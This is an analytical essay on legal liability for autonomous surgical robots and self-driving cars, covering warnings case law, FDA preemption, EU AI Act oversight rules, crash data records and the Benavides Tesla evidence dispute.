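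A manufacturer can also be liable for inadequate warnings. Under American law, it can usually meet its duty to warn a patient by warning the doctor, whom courts call a learned intermediary. The doctor knows both the product and the patient, and is expected to decide what the patient needs to know. If Intuitive tells a surgeon that a robot is unsuitable for certain patients, it normally does not have to warn each patient too.

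In 2017, the Washington Supreme Court decided whether a manufacturer that has warned the surgeon must also warn the hospital. Fred Taylor's prostate operation in 2008 was his surgeon's first with the da Vinci robot without a supervising expert. The surgeon had performed 80 to 100 open prostate operations but only two supervised robotic ones. Experts testified at trial that surgeons need 150 to 250 procedures to become confident with the robot.

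Intuitive had advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier surgery on the lower abdomen, and to tilt them steeply head down. Taylor had an index of 39 and had undergone three such operations, and because of his weight the surgeon did not tilt him steeply. During the operation, Taylor's rectum was torn. He suffered respiratory and kidney failure, could no longer walk unaided, and died about four years later.

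The surgeon and the hospital settled before the trial. The jury then found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning the surgeon. On appeal, the court in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (Owens, 2017) set the verdict aside and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital.

The court started with Washington's product liability statute, which requires adequate warnings "with the product". The hospital had bought the robot, so the warnings had to reach the hospital. A surgeon is an intermediary between the manufacturer and the patient but has no duty to pass warnings on to the hospital. The hospital also needs the warnings because it decides which surgeons may use the robot. Owens compared warning only the surgeon to an aircraft manufacturer giving manuals to the pilots but not to the airline.

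The court also held that strict liability governs claims about the warnings. Intuitive had relied on an exception for products that are useful but cannot be made completely safe, such as some vaccines. Owens pointed out that the exception applies only if the product comes with proper warnings. A manufacturer therefore cannot use the exception to have its warnings judged more leniently.

Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, called the decision an unwarranted expansion of the law. The criticism has some merit, since the statute does not say who must receive the warnings, and Taylor's surgeon already had the advice he disregarded. But a hospital with the same advice might have required more than two supervised operations. The court did not find Intuitive liable, and it allowed the new jury to consider whether the surgeon's own negligence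 had broken the link between any missing warning and the injury. Courts in other states need not follow the ruling.

In the half-second example, an instruction to watch the robot would not be a useful warning, because watching could not have prevented the cut. A useful warning would state the distance from a blood vessel within which nobody could stop the robot in time. The surgeon could then finish the last few millimetres by hand, and the hospital could require surgeons to do so. If the manufacturer gave such a warning and the surgeon ignored it, much of the blame would shift back to the surgeon.

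### How the FDA's route to market affects a claim

How a device reached the American market can determine whether a patient may sue. Under a 1976 federal law, states may not impose safety requirements on a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. A jury's finding that a design was defective can count as such a requirement.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared. Clearance means the agency found the device substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA had not set detailed safety requirements for that pacemaker, so there were none for the patient's claims to conflict with. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the court barred claims over a heart catheter that had gone through premarket approval, a much fuller review of safety and effectiveness. Patients can still sue over an approved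 device if the manufacturer broke the federal requirements, for example by selling a unit that did not match the approved design.

The FDA cleared the da Vinci in 2000, so claims like Taylor's can generally go ahead. The law is less settled for new types of device that reach the market through a third route, called De Novo, as the AquaBeam did.

More autonomy could therefore make it harder to sue. If a robot is unlike anything on sale, its manufacturer cannot show that it is equivalent to an existing device, so it needs premarket approval unless it qualifies for the De Novo route. If the robot in the example had that approval, the patient could not simply argue that it should have had an automatic stop. Patients could lose the design claim just when robots had become too independent for a claim against the surgeon to be realistic.

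### How the answer shifts as autonomy rises

The table applies the half-second cutoff to the levels of surgical autonomy described earlier. No robot used in hospitals has reached Level 4 or 5, so the last two rows are predictions.

| Level | Surgeon | Hospital | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Liable if a careless hand movement caused the cut | Liable for poor training or maintenance | Liable if a defect made the instrument move without a command |
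| 2 and 3 | Liable for a careless plan, inattention that made a difference, or a poor response to the bleeding | The same, and for using a system it knew to be unreliable | Liable if a defect caused the robot to leave its path |
| 4 | Liable mainly for using the robot on an unsuitable patient, or for not intervening when there was time | Liable for poor selection and monitoring of the system | Liable for defective decisions as well as movements |
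| 5 | No surgeon takes part | Liable for offering the operation without adequate safeguards | The main defendant |

Law reviews have begun to discuss which liability standard should apply to the higher levels of autonomy, as in Cho's *Liability Standards In Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (2026). One proposal distinguishes robots that replace a doctor from those that assist one. In Brookings' *When medical robots fail*, law professor Frank Pasquale argues that strict liability is more suitable than negligence when a robot replaces a doctor entirely.

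That distinction works poorly for the half-second cut. A Level 3 robot with a surgeon watching seems to be an assistant, so the less strict rule would apply, even though the robot was operating for that half-second and the surgeon could not intervene. The distinction would work better if courts applied it to each task instead of to the whole operation.

In *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation*, Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2022) expect surgeons, support staff and robots to increasingly share the work of surgery, with manufacturers involved through their robots. They distinguish performing an operation from overseeing and supporting it. In the example, the robot was performing the operation, the surgeon was overseeing it, and nurses were supporting both. A mistake by the support staff, such as positioning the patient wrongly on the table, could also send a tool off its path.

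They propose "Robo-Terms", standard clauses that would settle in advance who is responsible for what. They modelled these on Incoterms, international trade terms that fix, for example, whether the buyer or seller bears the loss if goods sink at sea. They also suggest an impact assessment to help developers comply with a framework for operators' skills, and a standard system for reporting adverse events.

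A contract between the hospital and the manufacturer could make the manufacturer bear the cost of any cut made outside the approved plan. This would avoid a dispute between them, but it would not bind a patient who never signed it. A manufacturer with a strong market position could also use the same kind of clause to unfairly shift its losses onto hospitals. Hashimoto and colleagues note that suppliers of AI systems may already use disclaimers and indemnities to allocate risk.

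### May a surgeon rely on a robot as on a colleague?

In much of continental Europe, a surgeon's mistake can lead to a criminal charge as well as a claim for money. Under the Swiss Criminal Code, a person is negligent if they fail to take the care that the circumstances and their personal abilities require. De Snaijer explains in *Trusting Robots* that this duty extends only to what is humanly possible. If a careful surgeon could not have regained control in time to prevent the injury, the surgeon has not committed an offence, which would clear the surgeon in the half-second example.

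The excuse does not cover a surgeon who should not have been operating. Under Swiss law, taking on a task one cannot handle is itself negligent, so a surgeon who does not understand the robot's alarms, or could not finish the operation without the robot, is at fault as soon as the operation begins.

De Snaijer is more concerned about a surgeon who does have time to intervene but has relied on the robot. Swiss law lets members of a team assume that the others will do their jobs properly unless there are concrete signs otherwise. A surgeon, for example, does not have to check every dose the anaesthetist gives. Courts developed this principle of trust for road traffic, where a driver may assume that others will obey the rules, but they have applied it only to people. One reason is that a robot cannot commit a crime, so excusing the surgeon could leave nobody responsible.

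De Snaijer would extend the principle to robots that an independent body has certified as safe. A surgeon using one would still have to supervise the operation and respond to signs of trouble, but would not have to check every small movement. The surgeon would have to start by distrusting an uncertified or experimental robot.

Suppose the robot drifts off its path for five seconds while the surgeon checks the patient's blood pressure. Under present law, a prosecutor could argue that the surgeon should have been watching the tool. Under De Snaijer's rule, the surgeon could answer that the robot was certified and had given no sign of a fault. That seems reasonable for a brief and necessary glance away. But certification shows only that this type of robot met a standard, and this particular robot may still be malfunctioning. The surgeon also may not be able to ask the robot what it is doing,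 as they could with a human colleague.

Vuletić and Koprivčić, a criminal lawyer and a surgeon from Croatia, think in *Who is Liable for the Mistake in Treatment* (2023) that existing criminal law is adequate as long as a surgeon supervises the robot. In their view, the surgeon still has the decisive influence and is therefore criminally responsible, although a more autonomous robot makes it easier to argue that the surgeon was not to blame or did not cause the harm. They describe a Croatian case in which prosecutors dropped a complaint against three doctors who had failed to order tests, because experts could not establish that prompt testing would have saved the patient. A surgeon who looked away during the half-second could make the same argument, since watching would not have saved the artery.

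They think the law breaks down when a robot is fully autonomous. Criminal liability for a medical error normally requires a breach of professional standards, and they expect that a robot programmed with those standards would almost never breach them. Prosecutors who charged the programmer or manufacturer would have to prove that the defendant caused the injury and could have foreseen it.

Their first point is too optimistic about the machines. A robot can misread the scene and then apply the right rule, for example by using the correct technique to clip the wrong duct. They recognise this when they discuss Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, and suggest that criminal law should look more at how people prepared the system. In the half-second example, that would mean asking who tested the robot near blood vessels and what the testers knew about its errors.

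The two papers also disagree about what existing robots can do. Vuletić and Koprivčić treat STAR, an experimental robot that stitches soft tissue, as an example of full autonomy. De Snaijer reports that it needed some human help in 40% of cases. If courts made liability depend on a robot's level of autonomy, the parties would first dispute which level applied.

### Should the surgeon remain finally responsible?

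Vuletić and Koprivčić want the final decision in an operation to stay with a person. They recall a patient with a gunshot wound to the neck during the war in Croatia in the early 1990s. The textbook treatment was to repair the carotid artery, but other badly wounded people were waiting, so the surgeons tied it off, knowing this could cause a fatal stroke. The patient survived without complications. Vuletić and Koprivčić doubt a machine programmed with professional guidelines would have made that choice.

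There are also practical reasons to hold the surgeon liable. A patient knows who the surgeon is but may never learn who wrote the software. A surgeon who expects to answer for the result has a reason to refuse a robot that seems unsafe. Surgeons seem to accept this responsibility. Hashimoto and colleagues cite interview studies in which surgeons generally saw themselves as the "captain of the ship". Courts have also been reluctant to excuse doctors who blamed faulty guidelines or diagnostic software.

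The argument against holding the surgeon liable is that half a second was too little time to prevent the cut. Liability would punish the surgeon for failing to do the impossible and make them a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure of the manufacturer's system. It would also give the manufacturer less reason to add an automatic stop, the only thing that could have prevented the cut.

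De Snaijer points out that a surgeon risks prosecution if a robot injures someone, but could also be liable for operating by hand if the robot would have been safer. Fear of liability can also distort treatment. Vuletić and Koprivčić describe "defensive medicine", in which doctors order needless tests to protect themselves, and a surgeon might avoid a good robot for the same reason.

The carotid story supports giving surgeons the final decision when they have time to make one, but not holding them liable for movements they could not have changed. A fair rule would leave the surgeon responsible for choosing the robot, approving the plan, supervising with reasonable care and treating the injury. The manufacturer would be liable for the movement unless the surgeon's plan or the hospital's maintenance had caused it.

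### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A surgical robot is high-risk if an outside body has to assess the product before sale and the AI either controls a safety function or is itself a medical device. This definition should cover a robot that uses AI to decide where to cut. The Act does not cover a robot that only copies the surgeon's hand movements and contains no AI.

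The person overseeing the robot must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A separate article requires the hospital, as the user of the system, to give this task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

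Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum time for a person to react, so a manufacturer could argue that providing a stop button is enough to comply. The patient could argue that oversight is not effective if the button can stop the robot only after it has cut an artery. The patient has the better argument, because the Act requires oversight measures to match the system's risks and autonomy, and lets manufacturers build them into the machine. The robot must also halt in a "safe state", which is difficult in surgery because stopping may leave a vessel bleeding.

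The duty does not yet apply to surgical robots because the EU postponed it in an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, that took effect on 27 July 2026. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026), the new date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems. Robots on the market by August 2028 generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly.

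The Act does not specify who compensates an injured patient, but a breach of Article 14 could help prove a defect under the EU's new Product Liability Directive.

### How surgery differs from driving

Villanueva's *The Legal Battle with the Future of Autonomous Surgical Robotics* uses the rules for automated cars and aircraft as a model for surgical robots. The comparison works for reaction times, which are as limited in an operating theatre as on a motorway, but less well for the people involved.

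A surgeon is a trained specialist, whereas a driver may not have read the car's manual. De Snaijer cites a Swiss surgeon who recommends at least 15 operations at the da Vinci's console to become familiar with it and another 50 to operate it correctly. The law can therefore require more of a surgeon in choosing patients, checking plans and preparing for emergencies, but it cannot require a faster reaction than people are capable of.

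Unlike a pedestrian, who never agrees to share the road with an automated car, the patient has also agreed to the operation. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court required doctors to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. Counsel suggests that before a robotic operation, doctors should probably also disclose the surgeon's training and the plan for converting to conventional surgery. Hashimoto and colleagues would also have them explain clearly what the AI does and what the surgeon does.

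If the surgeon in the example had explained that the robot could cut a vessel before anyone could stop it, the patient could not claim that the surgeon failed to disclose the risk. Consent to that risk would not excuse a careless plan, and it should not excuse a defective robot. If the surgeon had said nothing, the patient might have a claim even though the surgeon's technique was faultless. In most American states, however, the patient would have to show that a reasonable patient told of the risk would have refused the operation.

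Finally, the hospital chose the robot. Most drivers also choose their own car, but they have no technical staff to test it, whereas a hospital can compare robots, decide who may use them and withdraw one that performs badly. A hospital could also pay the patient first and then claim against the manufacturer, as British insurers must do for listed automated cars. Counsel suggests that a similar scheme of strict liability and compulsory insurance could suit healthcare robots, although nobody had formally proposed one in Britain at the time. A hospital would be much better placed than a patient to claim against the manufacturer, provided it had not signed away that right when it bought the robot.

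## How can anyone prove who was in control?

When control switches between the driver and the car less than a second before a crash, nobody in the car can reliably say afterwards who had it. Proof has to come from time-stamped records, and the manufacturer usually holds the most detailed ones. A driver or victim may need a court order to get them and an expert to interpret them.

### What a car records

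Suppose a car's automatic steering switches off 0.4 seconds before the car hits a barrier, and the driver brakes at about the same moment. Either the system switched itself off or the driver's braking did it. The manufacturer can call the second case an override, so which event came first may decide how people describe the crash. In Wang and Zhou's recordings from real roads, drivers who acted before the system disengaged did so by a median of only 0.08 seconds.

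Most new cars in the United States have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data when an airbag deploys or the car's speed changes abruptly. Federal rules do not require carmakers to install one, but they specify what it must save, including speed, accelerator position and braking for the last five seconds, at two readings per second. In December 2024 NHTSA raised this to 20 seconds at ten readings per second for future models. Neither version requires the recorder to save whether automation was on. At two readings per second, a 0.4-second handover can fall between readings, and even ten per second may be too few to show which of two events 0.08 seconds apart came first.

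Manufacturers' own logs can show what the car detected, what braking and steering commands it sent, and how hard the driver turned the wheel. After a serious crash, a Tesla compiles camera video, sensor data and internal signals into a single file, which the company calls a snapshot. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Philip Koopman describes a second source, a memory card inside the car's main computer whose data can go back to the day of purchase. The card is behind the dashboard, and its proprietary format makes the data very hard to extract. But logs do not always establish who was in control. NHTSA, which can legally demand such data, still classed 131 of the 956 crashes in its Autopilot investigation as indeterminate.

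UN Regulation No. 157 requires Level 3 lane-keeping systems to have a third kind of record, the data storage system for automated driving. It must log each time the lane-keeping system turns on or off, and whether a button, the steering, the brake or the accelerator ended the automation. It must also log takeover requests and the reasons for them, emergency manoeuvres, minimal risk manoeuvres and severe failures.

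The regulation requires times only to the nearest second, with an accuracy of plus or minus one second. If several events share a time, the record must preserve their order. The record can therefore show that the takeover request came before the driver braked, but not whether the driver had 0.3 seconds or 1.3. The system also records when the event data recorder was triggered, which helps investigators match the two records.

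| Record | What it can help to show | What it cannot show by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed and braking in the last seconds | Whether automation was on, or why it switched off |
| Manufacturer's log | What the car detected and did, and what the driver did to the controls | What the driver saw or understood |
| Regulation 157 storage | What ended the automation, and in what order events happened | The exact length of a handover of under a second |

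Access to data depends on the type of record and the country. In the United States, data in an event data recorder belong to the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order. Regulation 157 leaves access to national law. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires Level 3 cars to store the time and position of every change of control, takeover request and technical fault. If someone else needs these data to pursue or defend a claim after a crash, the keeper must arrange for that person to receive them. The law normally requires deletion after six months, or after three years if the car was in a crash.

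### One crash under three counting rules

Crash statistics need a rule for deciding when automation was involved. Suppose a Level 2 system disengages at 30 metres per second, and the car hits a barrier three seconds later, 90 metres further on. The table shows whether this crash, and one 12 seconds after disengagement, would count as an automation crash under each of three rules.

| Time from disengagement to crash | Only if on at impact | On within 5 seconds | On within 30 seconds |
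|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | No | Yes | Yes |
| 12 s | No | No | Yes |

Tesla uses the five-second rule in its published safety statistics. NHTSA uses 30 seconds in its standing order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automation. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order, NHTSA explains that this window allows for the time needed to hand over control and for drivers who are confused about what the automation is doing. The order also counts failed attempts to switch the system on during those 30 seconds.

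In the three-second crash, a driver who has just looked up may barely have begun to brake. A rule based only on the moment of impact would classify this as an ordinary crash by a human driver, even though the automation controlled the car's speed and position until three seconds earlier. A rule that covers the five seconds before impact would include this crash but could miss those that happen longer after the automation disengages. It could leave out up to 12 of the 55 crashes after accidental steering overrides that NHTSA studied in detail.

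The 30-second rule has the opposite weakness. It includes cases where a driver takes over calmly, drives for 20 seconds and then runs a red light. That is acceptable for a regulator looking for possible defects, because an investigator can discard irrelevant cases later. The rule would be a poor way to decide who pays, and the order does not use it for that.

The two counts differ in more than their choice of window. NHTSA notes that Tesla typically reports its crash rates as miles driven per deployment of an airbag or similar device, so those rates exclude any crash without such a deployment, no matter how recently Autopilot was on.

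Journalists have sometimes drawn too much from these figures. The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems* stated in 2022 that NHTSA had found at least 16 cases in which Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. The interval of less than a second was an average, so it may have been longer in some of the sixteen crashes.

The same article reported that Teslas accounted for 273 of the first 392 Level 2 crashes that companies disclosed under the order. That number does not show that Teslas crashed more often per mile, because Tesla had many more Level 2 cars on the road than most competitors and its cars report serious crashes automatically. Most of the other carmakers that NHTSA questioned mainly waited for customers to file claims.

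### What companies must report now

NHTSA loosened the order in 2025. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since 16 June 2025, a company must report a Level 2 crash within five days of learning of it if:

- someone died or went to hospital;
- an airbag deployed;
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

For cars at Level 3 and above, a crash also qualifies if a vehicle had to be towed away. Companies report less serious crashes of these cars monthly, but can leave out many in which another vehicle hit theirs and the damage was $1,000 or less. They no longer have to file a report in months without crashes, update old reports when nothing has changed, or duplicate another company's report. The one-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes no longer applies.

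The order is due to run for three years from its issue in April 2025. In May 2026, NHTSA gave notice that it would keep the order unchanged after considering 14 comments, one of which asked the agency to drop Level 2 altogether. NHTSA replied that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations. It asked the White House budget office to renew the approval that federal agencies need to collect information, because the previous approval, from March 2023, lasted three years. It also planned to make the order a permanent regulation.

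The reports are less useful to outsiders than they could be. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential three items that anyone trying to work out who was in control would want: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA also says that in earlier reports companies labelled some Level 2 systems as more highly automated, and some more highly automated systems as Level 2. Some commenters wanted independent verification, but the agency declined to require it, arguing that checks would delay the reports and that it can investigate further itself.

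### The missing snapshot in Benavides

The lawsuit over the Key Largo crash, in which a jury found Tesla one-third responsible, shows how much can depend on a single file. Electrek (2025) reports that within about three minutes of the crash, on 25 April 2019, the car had uploaded a snapshot of its data to Tesla. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do.

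About two months later, a highway patrol investigator, David Riso, took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. One of them, the Autopilot unit, still contained the deleted snapshot. A technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told Riso the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. Switching the unit on was risky because it could start a software update and overwrite the deleted snapshot.

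The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla found video from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs, but said it could not find a snapshot. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla said it had searched its servers for the identification numbers of the car's Autopilot computer and of the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

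In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the computers from the highway patrol. They hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had spent years recovering data from damaged Teslas. Thadani and Siddiqui report that he found the key data within minutes in a forensic copy of the Autopilot unit's memory. He also found confirmation that Tesla's servers had received the snapshot just after the crash. Tesla then acknowledged having the data all along.

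The plaintiffs used the snapshot to make a video of what the car had detected. The car registered a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds of travel at 62 mph. The video also showed that the car had planned a path through the spot where the couple were standing. The plaintiffs said other log data would prove that the radar had detected the parked car from more than 350 feet away, or nearly four seconds.

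These distances matter because a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 180 feet to stop from 62 mph. At that rate, the car would still have hit the parked car at about 15 mph if it had started braking 170 feet away, but it could have stopped well short from 350 feet.

Both sides used the video to support their case. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, argued that it showed the driver, George McGee, would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, stressed that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Both arguments can be right, which is consistent with the jury's decision to divide the fault.

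According to the sanctions order, the plaintiffs asked Judge Bloom before the trial to enter judgment against Tesla for withholding the data, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective without further proof. She refused in April 2025, finding too little evidence that Tesla had deliberately hidden or destroyed anything and noting that the plaintiffs had received everything three months before the trial. She called Tesla's conduct a "negligent failure" and ordered the company to pay the costs of recovering and testing the data.

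The jury nevertheless heard a reconstruction expert testify that Tesla had deleted data from the car after the crash (Bolado, 2025, *Plaintiffs' Expert Says Tesla Deleted Data From Crashed Car*). Jurors also watched a deposition in which a Tesla engineer could not explain what had happened to the data (Bolado, 2025, *Deleted Data, Juror DQ Heat Up Tesla Fatal Crash Trial*). Testimony from a software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team suggested that someone at Tesla had probably acted to delete the copy on its servers. Smith told the jury that the company had not thought it had the data and would never have hidden something so helpful to its case.

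Tesla later complained that this evidence was irrelevant and had "led the jury astray", as Fortune (2025) reports. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla pointed out that Bloom had found the handling of the data too remote from the injuries to support punitive damages. Tesla is partly right, because nothing it did with the file after the crash could have caused the crash. But jurors could reasonably consider the missing file when deciding how far to trust Tesla's account. Bloom let the verdict stand, and nobody outside the jury knows how much the dispute influenced it.

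Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he could not extract the file from a car that crashed today. If he is right, future plaintiffs will depend more on what the manufacturer discloses.

### What American courts do about missing evidence

Federal courts can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence it should have kept. The heaviest penalties, such as telling jurors to presume that the lost data were unfavourable, require proof that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

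eDiscovery Law's *Barry v. Big M Transp. Inc* (2017) summarises a case in which a trucking company failed to preserve data from a lorry's control module after a severe crash. The judge allowed the jury to hear that the data were missing but refused to instruct it to assume the worst. The company had not acted intentionally, and the plaintiffs could reconstruct the lorry's speed from other evidence.

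That approach works less well for a late handover. Skid marks and damage can show a vehicle's speed, but not whether the software or the driver ended the automation. If a manufacturer carelessly loses the only log, the driver may have no other way to prove which one did.

A driver or victim should therefore act quickly. Koopman advises making sure that nobody touches the car's computer after a serious crash. In Legal Daily, Qi Ming, the legal specialist at Geely, advises Chinese drivers to save the dashcam video, tell the manufacturer at once that driver assistance was involved, and ask it to preserve its logs, including any takeover requests. If the manufacturer will not supply the data, drivers can ask the police or a court to order it to.

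### Inferring fault from the crash itself

Victims do not always need to find the fault in the software. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that courts can infer it from the accident, using an old rule of negligence called *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". For example, a passer-by hit by a barrel falling from a warehouse window need not explain how it fell. The rule traditionally requires that the accident be of a kind that rarely happens without negligence, and that the defendant controlled whatever caused it.

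Casey's main example is a collision in San Francisco in December 2017. A car from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, began to change lanes at 12 mph, then returned to its original lane and clipped a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, who had moved into the gap. The police report blamed Nilsson. He sued General Motors, claiming that the car itself had driven negligently. Casey argues that detailed logs make it easier to infer fault in such cases, so lawmakers don't need Abraham and Rabin's proposed replacement for ordinary liability law.

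Casey's approach is persuasive when a car is plainly driving itself. If a Level 3 car hits a stationary van while its driver lawfully reads email, a jury can infer that something was wrong with the car without seeing its code. At Level 2 the inference is weaker, because a crash into a parked fire engine also suggests that the driver was not watching. If the system switches off half a second before impact, the manufacturer will dispute that the system was in control. The court then needs the log to decide whether the rule applies, so the approach reduces the need for software experts more than it reduces dependence on the manufacturer.

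### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products marketed from 9 December 2026, goes further by changing what happens when a manufacturer does not produce its evidence. The directive also treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect it introduces through an update or fails to correct with a necessary safety update.

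An injured person who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which could help a victim when a log is in a proprietary format.

The court must presume that the product was defective if:

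- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered;
- the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

If the claimant has shown a defect and the harm is typical of it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with a log showing that the driver pressed the accelerator to the floor.

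The first presumption does not depend on intent. In a case like Benavides, a European court that had ordered disclosure could have presumed a defect when Tesla failed to produce the snapshot, even if the company had just searched badly. Tesla could still have tried to rebut the presumption once it found the file, but the presumption would give a manufacturer a strong reason to search properly the first time.

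Under the directive, a driver's carelessness does not reduce what a manufacturer owes an injured bystander, although the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the driver. In Florida, by contrast, Tesla owes only its own share of the compensatory damages. If the injured person is the careless driver, a European court can reduce or refuse the award.

Cars already on the market generally stay under the 1985 directive, which requires the victim to prove the defect and the causal link. A software update that substantially modifies an older car may bring it under the new rules. Member states have to write the new directive into national law, and their courts will have to decide how much evidence makes a claim plausible.

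The directive covers only claims for compensation, so it does not directly help a driver facing criminal charges. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims against users of AI systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so. Negligence claims against a driver or hospital therefore still depend on national rules of evidence.

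Drivers may also be able to get their data under the EU's Data Act. Since September 2025, it has let users of connected products, including cars, request readily available data that their use has generated. The Act does not cover everything a manufacturer infers from those data, so a driver might receive the sensor readings but not the company's analysis of them.

### What surgical robots record

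Surgical robots can log errors, instrument movements and the surgeon's use of the controls. Intuitive Surgical has supplied researchers with a recorder that captures such data, along with video, from its da Vinci robot. But surgery does not appear to have an equivalent of the American rules on vehicle event data recorders, which specify what a recorder must save and how often.

In the earlier example, a robot cut an artery half a second after leaving its planned path. Video at 30 frames per second would capture that half-second in 15 frames, enough to time the cut closely but not to show why the tool moved. To determine that, an engineer needs the planned path, the position the software commanded and the position the arm reached, all recorded on the same clock.

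If the commands to the robotic arm departed from the surgical plan, the software is the likely cause. If the commands were correct but the arm did not follow them, a mechanical fault is more likely. If both the commands and the arm's movements matched the plan, the patient's body may have moved or the plan may have been wrong. The log should also record when the surgeon pressed the stop control, which could prove that the surgeon reacted as fast as anyone could.

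The hospital usually has the video, if anyone recorded and kept it, but may need the manufacturer to interpret the robot's logs. American patients have a right to their medical records, but these do not necessarily include a machine's technical data, so patients may have to sue before they can demand the logs. Many states also shield hospitals' internal safety reviews from disclosure, and a hospital may argue that its recordings belong to such a review.

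In the EU, the Product Liability Directive lets a patient seek the logs from the manufacturer, but not from a hospital that only used the robot. The Data Act gives the robot's user a right to its data, but that user will normally be the hospital, so a patient may depend on the hospital's cooperation. From August 2028, the EU AI Act will require surgical robots that are high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and hospitals to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short for a patient who learns only later that the robot, rather than an ordinary complication, caused the injury.
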